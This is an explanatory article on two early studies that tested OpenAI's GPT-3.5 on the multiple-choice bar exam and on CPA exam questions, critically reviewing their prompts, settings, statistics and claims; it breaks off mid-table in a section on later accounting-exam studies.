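# "GPT Takes the Bar Exam" and the CPA exam study: GPT-3.5 on two professional licensing tests

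## The two exams, the model and the authors

In December 2022 two American legal scholars, Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 answer the multiple-choice half of the exam that most US states use to license lawyers. They reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that the model got 50.3% of the questions right with the best prompt and settings. Random guessing would have earned 25%, and human test-takers average 68%. Two weeks later, with Jillian Bommarito and Jessica Katz, they published *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (2023), which tested the same model on the licensing exam for accountants. The model scored 14.4% on a sample exam section heavy with tax calculations. Its best run reached 57.6% on 208 multiple-choice questions that the authors wrote themselves, leaving out arithmetic.

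### The Uniform Bar Examination

Each US state decides whom to admit as a lawyer, and bar exams once differed widely between states. Most states have now adopted the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE). The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit that also sells practice exams, writes the UBE. A typical candidate has seven years of higher education, including three in law school, and has spent weeks or months preparing for the exam. About one in five still fails on the first attempt.

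The UBE takes twelve hours over two days. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, their later study of a stronger OpenAI model, describe its format, and NCBE publishes the weights:

| Part | Format | Time | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 50% |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 | 30% |
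| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 20% |

In the performance test, candidates use a file of background material to produce a piece of legal writing. One of the July 2022 tasks was a memo on a domestic relations matter. State examiners grade the essays and the performance test, and NCBE scores the MBE, the only part Bommarito and Katz used in 2022.

The MBE covers seven subjects: contracts, torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), real property, evidence, criminal law and procedure, constitutional law, and civil procedure. According to NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE*, each subject supplies 25 scored questions. The other 25 of the 200 questions are unscored trial questions, which candidates cannot identify. Every question has four options, and there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so candidates who don't know the answer should guess. They have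 a little under two minutes per question.

Some editions of the MBE are harder than others, so NCBE converts the raw score, the number of correct answers, into a scaled score that can be compared across sittings (NCBE, *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*, 2026). Each state sets its own pass mark on the 400-point total. The mark is 266 in New York, Illinois and the District of Columbia, and 270 is enough in the vast majority of UBE states.

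Bommarito and Katz estimated that a raw score of roughly 60% on the MBE might convert to a scaled score of about 133. They treat 60% as a passing standard because a candidate who scores 133 on the MBE and does equally well on the written half gets exactly the 266 needed to pass. The 60% figure is a rule of thumb, and elsewhere in the paper they give a range of 58% to 62%. A scaled score of 133 is somewhat below average, since the national mean in 2022 was 138.3.

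No state passes candidates on the MBE alone. With a pass mark of 266, even a perfect MBE score of 200 would leave a candidate 66 points short. States generally set no minimum for any one part, so strong essays can make up for a weak MBE. A model that answered 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly would have matched a borderline candidate on half of the exam but would still have to take the other half.

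This exam is being phased out. NCBE (2026) reported that in July 2026, ten jurisdictions that had used the MBE gave a successor, the NextGen UBE, which produces a single score between 500 and 750. Another 44 still used the older format.

### How an MBE question works

In most MBE questions, examinees must apply the law to a short invented story containing both relevant and distracting details, rather than simply state a rule. Bommarito and Katz reprinted a public example, the second question in NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016). In it, a train has hit a man's car at an unguarded crossing, and he sues the railroad. A major issue is whether the train sounded its whistle. The railroad wants to call a resident who has lived near the crossing for 15 years. She was not there on the day of the accident, but she is prepared to testify that when she is home, the whistle always blows before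 the train reaches the crossing. Examinees must decide whether her testimony is admissible.

Options (A) and (B) are "no", (A) because she has no personal knowledge of the incident and (B) because habit evidence applies only to people, not businesses. The other two are "yes", (C) as evidence of a routine practice and (D) as a summary of her "present sense impressions".

The answer key gives C. Evidence law lets a party use an organization's routine practice to prove what it did on a particular day, and her 15 years beside the track give her a good basis for describing that practice. Option A is wrong because she is testifying about the pattern, which she knows first-hand, even though she did not hear this train. Option B misstates the rule, which also covers businesses. Option D names a real doctrine, but it applies to remarks people make during an event or just afterwards, not to courtroom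 testimony from memory.

A candidate who doesn't know the rule on routine practice can still improve their odds here. Recognizing that B and D are wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in two. Bommarito and Katz took a close interest in this ability to recognize wrong answers, as opposed to picking the right one, and called it "non-entailment" performance.

### The CPA Exam in January 2023

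The Uniform CPA Examination, or CPA Exam, is the licensing exam for certified public accountants (CPAs) in the United States. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), their professional body, writes it. When Bommarito and colleagues ran their test, before a restructuring due in 2024, the exam had four sections, which candidates took separately.

| Section | Main content | Pass rate in 2022 |
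|---|---|---|
| Auditing and Attestation (AUD) | Assessing risk, gathering audit evidence, reporting, professional ethics | 48.7% |
| Business Environment and Concepts (BEC) | Economics, financial management, internal controls, information technology | 59.7% |
| Financial Accounting and Reporting (FAR) | Financial statements of companies and of state and local governments | 44.9% |
| Regulation (REG) | Federal taxation, business law, ethics | 61.1% |

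The AICPA also sorts the exam's tasks by the kind of thinking they require, in public outlines called Blueprints. The four skill levels, from lowest to highest, are remembering and understanding, application, analysis, and evaluation. They derive from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of educational goals. For example, identifying and defining the main provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate governance, is remembering and understanding, while using them to find where a particular company falls short is application. The top two levels require more judgment, such as deciding whether an accounting estimate is reasonable. Arithmetic is also most common at these levels.

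Multiple-choice questions make up only part of the exam. Candidates also work through simulated tasks in which they read tables, financial statements and other records, then supply a figure or a short answer. In one question from the AICPA's sample Regulation exam, the candidate sees a list of a taxpayer's items, including a $6,000 loss on a sale and a $10,000 contribution of capital, and has to work out adjusted gross income. The arithmetic is easy, but the candidate has to know which items the tax code counts, and one wrong inclusion makes the total wrong. Guessing almost never works on a question with no options to choose from, so scores on this exam can fall far below the 25% expected from guessing on the MBE.

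A good score is also harder to define for the CPA exam. On the real exam, later questions depend on how the candidate did on earlier ones, and the AICPA does not publish how often candidates answer individual questions correctly. The pass rates above are the share of candidates who passed, not the share of questions they answered correctly. The accounting study has no figure comparable to the 68% human average on the MBE.

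### GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer. GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's informal name for a group of such models, trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Both papers use the name for one of these models, text-davinci-003, which was then the most advanced text-completion model OpenAI sold.

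GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI did not disclose the details of text-davinci-003, and the researchers could say only that it probably descended from GPT-3's design. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the last stage of its training, in which human graders compared the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and further training pushed text-davinci-003 towards outputs that would be rated highly. Scale AI supplied the human feedback, so it was describing a product it had helped make.

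The researchers used the model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), a service that lets one program send requests to another. Their software sent the text of each question along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The API returned the model's completion as text, which the software logged and scored against the answer key. This made it easy to run a whole exam many times with different instructions, but the researchers could not see the model's inner workings. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, so nobody can now repeat either experiment on the same model through the public API.

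Both headline results are "zero-shot", which means that the model got no worked examples and no extra training for the task. (A "few-shot" prompt would include some solved questions.) Bommarito and colleagues chose this setup to measure what they called the model's "intrinsic" capability. In a zero-shot test, a researcher may still try many wordings of the instructions and report the score from the one that works best, and the 50.3% and 57.6% are both scores of this kind.

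ChatGPT was a different model from text-davinci-003. It was released in November 2022 as a free research preview. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT for conversation from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. The two models were thus related but had different training. Much of the coverage confused them. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, named the test-taker as "ChatGPT-3.5" in *AI program earned passing bar exam scores on evidence and torts*. Illinois Tech Magazine, from Katz's own university, called ChatGPT the free demo version of text-davinci-003. The law professor Josh Blackman, a frequent co-author of both Bommarito and Katz, correctly wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that they had used a different OpenAI tool. Bommarito and Katz may have added to the confusion by listing "ChatGPT" among their paper's keywords.

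Confusing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 matters a little because their scores differ. When Katz and colleagues later gave both models the same MBE practice exam, an early version of ChatGPT averaged 49.2% and text-davinci-003 averaged 45.1%.

### The authors

Katz is a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, part of the Illinois Institute of Technology. The ABA Journal described Michael Bommarito as a professor at Michigan State University's law school. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) describes both as fellows of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. Their field is computational law, which treats statutes, contracts and court decisions as data that a computer can measure. In 2017 they published work on the complexity of legal systems and a study of the US regulatory ecosystem, and later papers compared the growth of statutes in the United States and Germany.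 In 2022 they helped create LexGLUE, a standard set of tests for language models on legal text.

The accounting paper had a different first author, Jillian Bommarito, who is a CPA. For the second set of questions, she prepared at least one question for every task in the AICPA's outlines that the set was meant to cover. She and Jessica Katz listed a company, 273 Ventures, as their affiliation, and the two men listed it alongside their academic posts.

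### Bar exam software before 2022

Researchers had already tried to make software answer bar exam questions. Bommarito and Katz described the results as mixed and said that even these required "significant exam-specific training". They cited a 2016 project in which Adam Wyner, Biralatei Fawei and Jeff Pan assembled a first collection of US bar questions for experiments. They also cited JEC-QA, a 2020 dataset from China's national exam, and a competition built on Japanese bar questions.

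One approach in this earlier work treated each question as textual entailment, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. For the train whistle question, a program would start from the story and the relevant law and judge each of the four options. But the relevant law is not in the question. Legal language adds to the difficulty, because ordinary words such as "security" have special meanings and terms such as "estoppel" hardly occur outside the law. The builders of older systems therefore had to add a great deal of legal knowledge by hand.

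OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 for general use, and the prompt contained only the exam question and a request for an answer in a set format. Bommarito and Katz, who between them had spent thousands of hours on related problems over two decades, wrote that they had not expected the model to do so well.

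## The bar exam test of December 2022

### The practice exam

In December 2022 Bommarito and Katz paid about $300 for NCBE's standard MBE preparation material and used one complete practice exam from it, a PDF dated 2019. They could not redistribute the questions, but other researchers could buy the same file. Their software extracted each question with its four options and stored the answer key separately. Scores from single runs in their online repository are exact multiples of 1/209, which implies that the practice exam had 209 questions, with 29 on torts and 30 on each of the other six subjects.

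A model can do well on an exam because the questions and answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The PDF dates from 2019 and GPT-3.5's training data ran to late 2021, so the exam could have been included. Bommarito and Katz entered excerpts from the questions into search engines and found no public copy. They had also chosen this PDF because its answer key is a table of letters at the back, without explanations. They argued that a model could probably have learned little from such a file even if it had been in the training data. These are fair reasons to think contamination unlikely, but search engines miss a lot of text, and only OpenAI could have checked the training data. Bommarito and Katz wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". The score of 50% shows that the model had not memorized the whole answer key.

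### Seven prompts

The wording of a prompt can change a language model's answers considerably, and nobody could predict which wording would work best. Bommarito and Katz therefore tried seven kinds of request:

1. a single answer
2. a single answer with an explanation
3. a best answer and a backup
4. a best answer and a backup, with an explanation
5. the two best answers, followed by a new prompt to choose between them
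6. a ranking of all four options
7. a ranking of the top three options

Number 5 copies a technique that many human test-takers learn, which is to strike out the weak options and then choose between the survivors.

Most of these prompts averaged between 42% and 46%, Bommarito and Katz reported in the revised version of their paper. The exception was the top-three ranking, which averaged about 50%. That prompt began "Please answer the following Bar Exam question in the following rank order format" and went on like this:

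```
First Choice: [letter]
Second Choice: [letter]
Third Choice: [letter]

Question: [text of the question]
(A) [option]
(B) [option]
(C) [option]
(D) [option]
Answer:
```

GPT-3.5 then continued the text with three lettered choices, and the first of these counted as its answer.

"GPT Takes the Bar Exam" has no explanation for this prompt's success, but speculates that it best combined the model's ability to reject wrong answers with its knowledge of the remaining options. But the prompts differed in more than the number of answers they asked for. According to the Bommarito and Katz repository, the first four told the model to imagine it was answering a bar exam question and named the subject, such as torts, while the best-scoring prompt did neither. The cleanest comparison is between ranking four options and ranking three, where the instructions differ by a single line. GPT-3.5 produces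 text in order, so it writes its first choice before its fourth, and it is hard to see why the extra line should lower the score substantially.

Part of the best prompt's lead may have been luck. The authors chose it from seven by its score on the same 209 questions they used for the headline result, and the highest of seven scores tends to overstate how well a prompt would do on other questions. The usual safeguard is to choose a prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. "GPT Takes the Bar Exam" does identify 50.3% as a best-prompt figure. In their later study, Katz and colleagues advised readers to use the 42–46% range for comparison instead, and GPT-3.5's average of 45.1% on a different practice exam falls within it.

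Requests for an explanation did not change the model's choices. The prompts asked for the letter first and the reason afterwards, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. For the train whistle question, GPT-3.5 correctly ranked C first, followed by D and A. Its explanation then presented all four options as true: that the testimony was admissible as routine practice, that it was admissible as present sense impressions, that it was inadmissible because the resident lacked personal knowledge, and that habit evidence applied only to people. The last claim is the false rule in option B, and if it were true, C would be wrong.

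Bommarito and Katz blamed the form of the question and thought GPT-3.5 might do even better on properly worded ones. The question is whether the testimony is admissible, which allows only a yes or a no, but the answer choices are four statements to evaluate. Better wording might help, but someone who knew the rule would not say that it excludes businesses, however the question was phrased. In this case, at least, the correct answer choice is poor evidence that the model applied the law correctly.

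### Settings, scoring and sampling error

The authors also varied four settings, though not all of them with every prompt. They tried temperatures from 0 to 1. They set "top_p" to 0.75 or 1, which restricts the model to the most likely next pieces of text that together make up that share of the probability. They set "best_of" to 1, 2 or 4, which makes the API generate that many completions and return the one with the highest average probability. The last setting capped the length of the response.

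Fewer than 1% of responses departed from the requested format, using phrases such as "My first choice is (D)", and the scoring program handled these with special rules. Nobody graded or altered a response by hand. Bommarito and Katz ran 107 sample exams, each a complete pass through the questions, and 41 of them used the winning prompt.

Those 41 runs averaged 49.97%, and the settings hardly affected the result:

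| Setting | Value | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 49.9% | 5 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 50.2% | 18 |
| Temperature | 1 | 49.8% | 18 |
| best_of | 1 | 49.5% | 15 |
| best_of | 2 | 50.3% | 14 |
| best_of | 4 | 50.2% | 12 |

The headline 50.3% matches the average of the 14 runs with best_of at 2, although "GPT Takes the Bar Exam" does not explain how the figure was calculated. The paper could have reported a higher number, since one combination of settings averaged 51.2% over three runs. The worst combination averaged 48.0%.

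The best temperature beat the worst by less than one question on the 209-question exam, where each question is worth almost half a percentage point. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Bommarito and Katz nonetheless credited "hyperparameter optimization", meaning the choice of settings, with improving the score. In the revised version, they described some differences as statistically significant but most as trivial in size. They still concluded that the model did better with a little randomness and with at least two candidate completions, but gaps of well under a percentage point are too small to establish either conclusion.

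The choice of exam questions is a much larger source of uncertainty. A model of the same ability would get a somewhat different score on a different exam. If it answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50%, that is about 3.5 percentage points on 200 questions and about nine on the 30 questions for a single subject.

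Repeating the exam does little to reduce the uncertainty in the score, because the questions are the same every time. The repository gives smaller error figures, 1.4 points for a group of six runs. This is the result of treating six passes through 209 questions as 1,254 separate questions, so it greatly understates how much the score might change on a new exam.

### The attempt at fine-tuning

Bommarito and Katz also tried to improve the model with further training, known as fine-tuning, on 200 simulated MBE questions that were not in the test. They trained six models, varying the prompts, whether the answer guide's explanations were included, and technical settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. All six did significantly worse than the original. They stopped there because good training questions were scarce. They suggested that the result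 might confirm risks of fine-tuning that other researchers had observed.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reports fine-tuning text-davinci-003, but OpenAI's documentation limited fine-tuning to four older base models, davinci, curie, babbage and ada. A customer quotes the passage in *Fine-Tuning the models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Those four lacked training in following instructions, and the passage lists text-davinci-003 as an example of a model that had it. Another customer tried to fine-tune text-davinci-003 and got the message "Invalid base model", as recorded in *Error when trying to fine tune divinci-003*. In *Just noticed this on fine-tuning (May explain a lot)*, a user describes similar errors with the newer versions of all four models. OpenAI later opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, another model in the series, as announced in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*.

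Bommarito and Katz do not mention special access from OpenAI, and without it their six models were probably versions of the older davinci. If so, the comparison with text-davinci-003 could not isolate the effect of the 200 practice questions the six had seen, because they had also started without the instruction training that made text-davinci-003 good at this kind of task. Their low scores would then be no evidence on whether GPT-3.5 itself could benefit from bar exam practice.

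Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues had more success with fewer questions in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), where they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Training on 20 practice questions per subject, 140 in all, raised its average score on a 200-question test from 35.8% to 52.5%. Using more questions did not raise the score further.

Much of that improvement may have come from following the answer format more reliably. Before training, 30.5% of the model's responses were malformed, and training on ten questions per subject cut this to 1.6%. If all the malformed responses counted as wrong, the untrained model already answered about half of the rest correctly. GPT-3.5 almost always followed the format, so it had much less to gain from such training.

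### Results by subject

With the winning prompt, GPT-3.5 trailed the human average in every subject:

| Subject | GPT-3.5 | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 63% | 65% |
| Torts | 62% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 52% | 59% |
| Constitutional law | 49% | 72% |
| Real property | 45% | 65% |
| Contracts | 45% | 70% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 35% | 71% |
| Overall | 50% | 68% |

The overall result is reliable for this exam and prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 50%, far above the 25% expected from guessing and 18 points below the human average, a gap of about five standard errors. The human figures are a rough benchmark, though. Katz and colleagues later said these came from BarNow, NCBE's online study platform, so the figures probably describe students practicing rather than candidates taking the exam, and the students may have answered different questions.

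The results for single subjects are much less reliable. Bommarito and Katz reported that GPT-3.5 had reached a passing rate in evidence and torts, and parity with humans in evidence. No state sets a pass mark for individual subjects, so they applied the rule of thumb for the whole MBE, 58% to 62%, to each one. They based the parity claim on the variation between their test runs, which doesn't account for chance in which 30 evidence questions were on the exam. Allowing for that, a score of 63% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%, so GPT-3.5 may have been as good as the average student at evidence questions or much worse.

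The deficits in the bottom four subjects are all more than two standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them on this exam. The largest, in criminal law, is about four standard errors. But criminal law was the model's second-best subject on the other practice exam that Katz and colleagues used, so it may not be a lasting weakness.

### Second and third choices

Bommarito and Katz considered two explanations for the model's weak subjects. The relevant law might have been missing from its training data or lost in later training. Or the model might have retained the law but failed to handle the complex, sometimes deliberately confusing language of the questions.

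"GPT Takes the Bar Exam" uses GPT-3.5's rankings of the answer options to distinguish between two possible reasons for its errors, a lack of legal knowledge and the design of the questions. By the paper's reasoning, if GPT-3.5 knew nothing about an area of law, its rankings should have little to do with which option was correct. If its second or third choice was very often correct, the design of the questions might be to blame. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and its top three 88% of the time, compared with the 50% and 75% expected from random guessing. The paper treats these results as a sign of very strong "non-entailment" performance, the ability to recognize wrong answers.

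Those baselines are too low because they assume that the first choice is also random. GPT-3.5's first choice was right half the time, and every correct first choice also counts as a top-two and top-three success. If the model had picked its second choice at random from the three remaining options, it would have been right in a third of the cases where its first choice was wrong, for a top-two accuracy of 50% + 50%/3, or about 67%. Its actual top-two accuracy was 71%. A random third choice would then have been right in half of the remaining 29%, for a top-three accuracy of 85.5%. The second choices therefore added about four points over chance and the third choices about two, compared with 21 and 13 points using the paper's baselines.

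When GPT-3.5's first choice was wrong, its second was right 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. Its first choice was wrong on about 105 questions, so the nine-point difference is just under two standard errors. The second choices were probably better than random guesses, but this exam gives only modest evidence of that.

The same calculation for each subject gives a mixed picture:

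| Subject | Top-two accuracy | With a random second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 84% | 75% |
| Torts | 72% | 74% |
| Civil procedure | 63% | 68% |
| Constitutional law | 67% | 66% |
| Real property | 72% | 63% |
| Contracts | 77% | 63% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 62% | 57% |

Contracts best fits the explanation in "GPT Takes the Bar Exam", because GPT-3.5's first choices scored poorly but its second choices were well above chance. Real property also fits. In constitutional law, where GPT-3.5 trailed humans by 23 points, its second choices were no better than random, which by the paper's reasoning suggests missing knowledge. Criminal law, the worst subject, falls in between. Each subject's score has a sampling error of about nine points, so none of these patterns is firm.

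"GPT Takes the Bar Exam" also reports that the model's top-two accuracy beat the human average in five of the seven subjects. The comparison is unfair because the model gets two attempts at each question and the humans get one.

Human scores give some reason to doubt that tricky questions were the main cause of GPT-3.5's errors. Bommarito and Katz took the human averages as evidence that some subjects are "trickier" than others. By that measure civil procedure was the trickiest, with a human average of 59%, yet GPT-3.5 was only seven points behind. It was 36 points behind in criminal law, which was among the easiest subjects for humans. If tricky wording were the main cause, the larger gap should have been in civil procedure, unless the wording that confuses a language model differs from the wording that confuses people.

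Good second choices are also compatible with missing knowledge. In the train whistle question, a student who only half remembers the rule on routine practice might hesitate between A and C, choose A, and put C second. The ranking would look good because the student knew enough to reject B and D, but the student would still have missed the question because they didn't fully know the rule. "GPT Takes the Bar Exam" could have separated the two explanations by asking GPT-3.5 to state the relevant rule for each question it missed, or by rerunning those questions without the distracting details.

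## The accounting exam test of January 2023

### Why the CPA Exam

Bommarito and colleagues wanted to measure performance in "knowledge work", a management term for jobs in which people are paid mainly to think. The bar exam was too narrow for this because it covers only what lawyers need. The CPA Exam covers some law, along with finance, accounting, technology and ethics. The AICPA builds it from a list of tasks that accountants perform, and revises it regularly. The researchers also pointed to the four largest accounting firms, which employ over a million people and sell almost every kind of professional service, including cybersecurity and legal advice. They therefore considered the CPA Exam the most comprehensive test of readiness for knowledge work. It still leaves out engineering, medicine and many other fields, so their results apply more to business services than to knowledge work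 in general.

The researchers expected GPT-3.5 to do poorly on the exam's calculations, because earlier research had found language models weak at arithmetic. A single score would have mixed this weakness with whatever the model knew about auditing or contract law, so they prepared two tests, an official sample exam full of calculations and a set of their own questions without any.

### The sample tax exam

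The AICPA offers free sample exams on its website. On January 3, 2023 the authors transcribed the one for Regulation (REG), the section on tax, business law and ethics, because it had the most even mix of calculation and verbal reasoning. It had 40 questions of three types:

| Question type | Questions | GPT-3.5 | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a dollar amount | 24 | 5.7–9.4% | About 0% |
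| Multiple choice | 15 | 22.3–28.1% | 22.67% |
| Look up a rule in reference material | 1 | 0% | About 0% |

The ranges cover the averages for different prompts and settings. The guessing rate for multiple choice is below 25% because some questions had five or six options.

Overall, GPT-3.5 scored 14.4%, or about six questions out of 40. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and skipped the rest would score 8.5% on average. Even with the best prompt, the model beat guessing on the multiple-choice questions by less than one question in 15.

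The paper prints the question on adjusted gross income with some words removed. The question lists a $6,000 loss on a sale, a $10,000 contribution of capital and a $3,000 write-off of something worthless, and the correct answer is $65,000. Suppose the taxpayer lost the $6,000 on shares and the $3,000 on a personal loan to a friend. US tax law generally treats both as capital losses, and a taxpayer without capital gains can deduct only $3,000 of such losses from other income in a year. Money put into a business as capital is not deductible. On these assumptions, the three items would reduce the taxpayer's income by only $3,000, so a model that subtracted the full $19,000 would be wrong by $16,000 even with correct arithmetic.

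The scoring software ignored differences in format, so it treated "(10,000)" and "-10,000" as the same answer, but the amount had to be right. A wrong total could therefore come from a mistake about tax law, a mistake in arithmetic, or both. The authors attributed the low scores to weak quantitative reasoning, which is plausible, but this exam can't show how much of the problem was arithmetic. They thought worked examples and a "scratchpad" in the prompt for common equations would help, but left both for future research.

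### 208 questions without arithmetic

For the other test, the authors went through every task in the AICPA's Blueprints and wrote questions for the two lower skill levels, which involve less arithmetic than the higher levels, analysis and evaluation. Where a section had fewer than 50 suitable tasks, they wrote extra questions for randomly chosen tasks from that group. Each section ended up with 50 to 54 questions, each with four options.

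One of the REG questions asks which type of contract does not have to be in writing. The options are a sale of goods for $500 or more, a promise to act as surety (to pay someone else's debt if they fail to), the sale of a house, and a lease of land for less than a year. The answer is the short lease. Anyone who remembers the rule can answer immediately, whereas the tax question above requires several rules and some arithmetic. The authors judged that at least 23 of their 53 REG questions required some application or analysis, so as many as 30 may have tested only recall.

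Contamination is much less of a concern here than in the bar exam study. The authors wrote these questions more than a year after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the data cannot have included them.

The authors tried ten prompts. Some told GPT-3.5 to imagine that it was taking the exam, designing it, or working as a tax professional or an accountant at a large firm. Others asked for its best and worst choices, a ranking of three options, or an explanation. They ran each prompt at three temperatures and two values of best_of, and repeated every combination three times, for 180 runs in all.

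The average score was 55.1%, and the ten prompts averaged between 51.1% and 56.9%. The authors call the top score, 57.6%, their best run, but it was almost certainly an average of six runs. One run through 50 questions can only give a multiple of 2%, but GPT-3.5 scored 69.7% on the 50 Business Environment and Concepts questions. An average of six runs, the number at each combination of prompt and temperature, would fit all four section scores and the total.

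The choice of prompt mattered less than in the bar exam study. The best result was 2.5 percentage points above the average, whereas the best bar exam prompt beat most of the others by four to eight points. The sampling error on 208 questions is about 3.4 points, so the best and average results both suggest that GPT-3.5 could answer a little over half of these questions, which required no calculations.

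Some prompts raised the score in one section and lowered it in another. The paper suggested that this reflected differences between the professions named in the prompts. But with ten prompts and only about 50 questions per section, some reversals would be likely by chance.

Removing the calculations probably helped GPT-3.5 a great deal, but it may not explain the whole improvement over the sample exam. The fairest comparison is between multiple-choice questions on the same section, REG, where GPT-3.5 got at most 28.1% on the AICPA's questions and 53.1% on those written for the CPA exam study. The gap is large, but with only 15 AICPA questions it is a little under two standard errors. The two sets also had different writers and covered different skill levels. The study could have measured the effect of removing calculations better by using two versions of each question, one with a calculation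 and one without.

### Second choices and explanations

GPT-3.5's second choices were much better than on the bar exam. With the best prompt, the correct answer was among its top two 82.1% of the time. The paper again compares this with 50%, but picking the second choice at random would have given about 72%.

| Section | First choice correct | Top-two accuracy | With a random second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
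| Auditing and Attestation | 57.1% | 84.9% | 71% |
| Business Environment and Concepts | 69.7% | 85.7% | 80% |
| Financial Accounting and Reporting | 51.0% | 82.4% | 67% |
| Regulation | 53.1% | 75.8% | 69% |
| Overall | 57.6% | 82.1% | 72% |

When the first choice was wrong, the second was right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. That difference is nearly five standard errors, so the ranking was informative. The corresponding figure on the bar exam was 42%, which was marginal evidence of the same effect.

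The high top-two accuracy may reflect the questions as well as the model. It is hard to write three wrong options that all look plausible, and exam boards try questions out on candidates before counting them toward scores. The study's questions had no such trial. If one or two of the wrong options were easy to dismiss, GPT-3.5 would often have had only two left to choose between, and its top-two accuracy would be high even where it didn't know the rule.

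Some of the prompts also asked GPT-3.5 to justify its answers and cite an authority. The study examined a sample of the responses and found that more than half of the correct answers came with a correct explanation and the right reference. But about 37% of all explanations, including those for wrong answers, cited at least one authority that the model had made up, an error known as hallucination. The study does not give the sample's size, so the rate is approximate, but it is high enough that an accountant using GPT-3.5 would have had to check every citation.

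### Older models

The authors gave the same questions to four older or smaller OpenAI models:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 55.1% |
| text-davinci-001 | 29.9% |
| text-babbage-001 | 25.2% |
| text-curie-001 | 20.4% |
| text-ada-001 | 9.7% |

Text-ada-001's score of 9.7% is far below the guessing rate, so a lack of accounting knowledge can't explain it. According to the authors, the model could barely follow instructions, so many of its responses presumably contained no usable answer. The low scores in the table therefore reflect both a lack of accounting knowledge and a failure to follow instructions.

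Among the earlier models, only text-davinci-001 scored noticeably above 25%, and its five-point lead is less than two standard errors. The 25-point jump to text-davinci-003 is certainly real. The study averaged text-davinci-003's scores over all runs and the other models' scores over a selection of prompts, but this could not account for such a large difference, because every prompt averaged above 51% with text-davinci-003. "GPT Takes the Bar Exam" had found the same pattern, and the CPA exam study took it as a sign that later models would improve further.

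### "Approaching human-level performance"

In their abstract, Bommarito and colleagues wrote that GPT-3.5 "appears to be approaching human-level performance" on the lower two skill levels when no calculation is involved. In the conclusion, they went further and described it as approaching or equal to "anecdotal test-taker performance".

The authors judged their 208 questions to be at least as difficult as real ones, based on their own experience and a comparison with commercial study material. They had no human scores to support this, because nobody sat the questions under exam conditions. They also noted that roughly half of candidates fail each section, as a sign of the exam's general difficulty.

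Pass rates do not show what percentage of questions candidates answered correctly. If every candidate answered 80% correctly, the pass rate would be 100% with a pass mark of 75% and zero with a pass mark of 85%. The CPA exam study warns readers not to compare the two kinds of percentage directly, but it plots them on the same chart. There, GPT-3.5's 53% of REG questions correct appears beside a 61% pass rate, which makes the model appear to have nearly passed.

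A test from the same month suggests that people were well ahead of GPT-3.5 in accounting. For *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot*, Wood, Lawson, Street and more than 300 other researchers tested ChatGPT on 28,085 questions from university accounting courses and textbooks. Students averaged 76.7% on the course assessments, while ChatGPT averaged 47.5%, or 56.5% with partial credit. The gap was about 20 points even with partial credit, though these were not CPA questions and ChatGPT was related to text-davinci-003 but not identical to it.

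Bommarito and colleagues acknowledged most of the other limits of their test. Their overall score gave too much weight to sections with few suitable tasks, such as Business Environment and Concepts, GPT-3.5's best section. They expected some of their questions to contain mistakes, and gave an auditing example where an experienced accountant might quibble with one of the options. They thought human oversight would probably remain necessary, for legal and ethical reasons, in tasks such as judging whether a company's accounting estimates are reasonable. They still predicted that future models could change knowledge work at least as much as search engines had.

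Unlike in the bar exam study, the researchers could also publish all the questions, along with their code and thousands of the model's responses, and they invited corrections. Anyone can now check whether the questions are as hard as the researchers believed. But AI companies may since have collected the questions as training data, which would make them less useful for testing newer models.

### Later tests of AI on accounting exams

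In April 2023 journalists gave ChatGPT a full practice exam from Surgent, a test preparation company, as described in Accounting Today's *We had ChatGPT take the CPA exam — and it failed*. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, scored 48% in Business Environment and Concepts, 46% in Auditing, 39% in Regulation and 35% in Financial Accounting. Ranked by score, the sections come in the same order as in the January study, which suggests that the pattern did not depend on who wrote the questions. The scores are probably too low, because the journalists did not give ChatGPT the documents that accompany some of the simulated tasks, reasoning that some human candidates don't read them either.

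A larger study in the journal *Review of Accounting Studies* tested OpenAI's models on multiple-choice practice questions for four accounting certifications, including the CPA. It shows how much each of several changes contributed:

| Model and method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 53.1% | |
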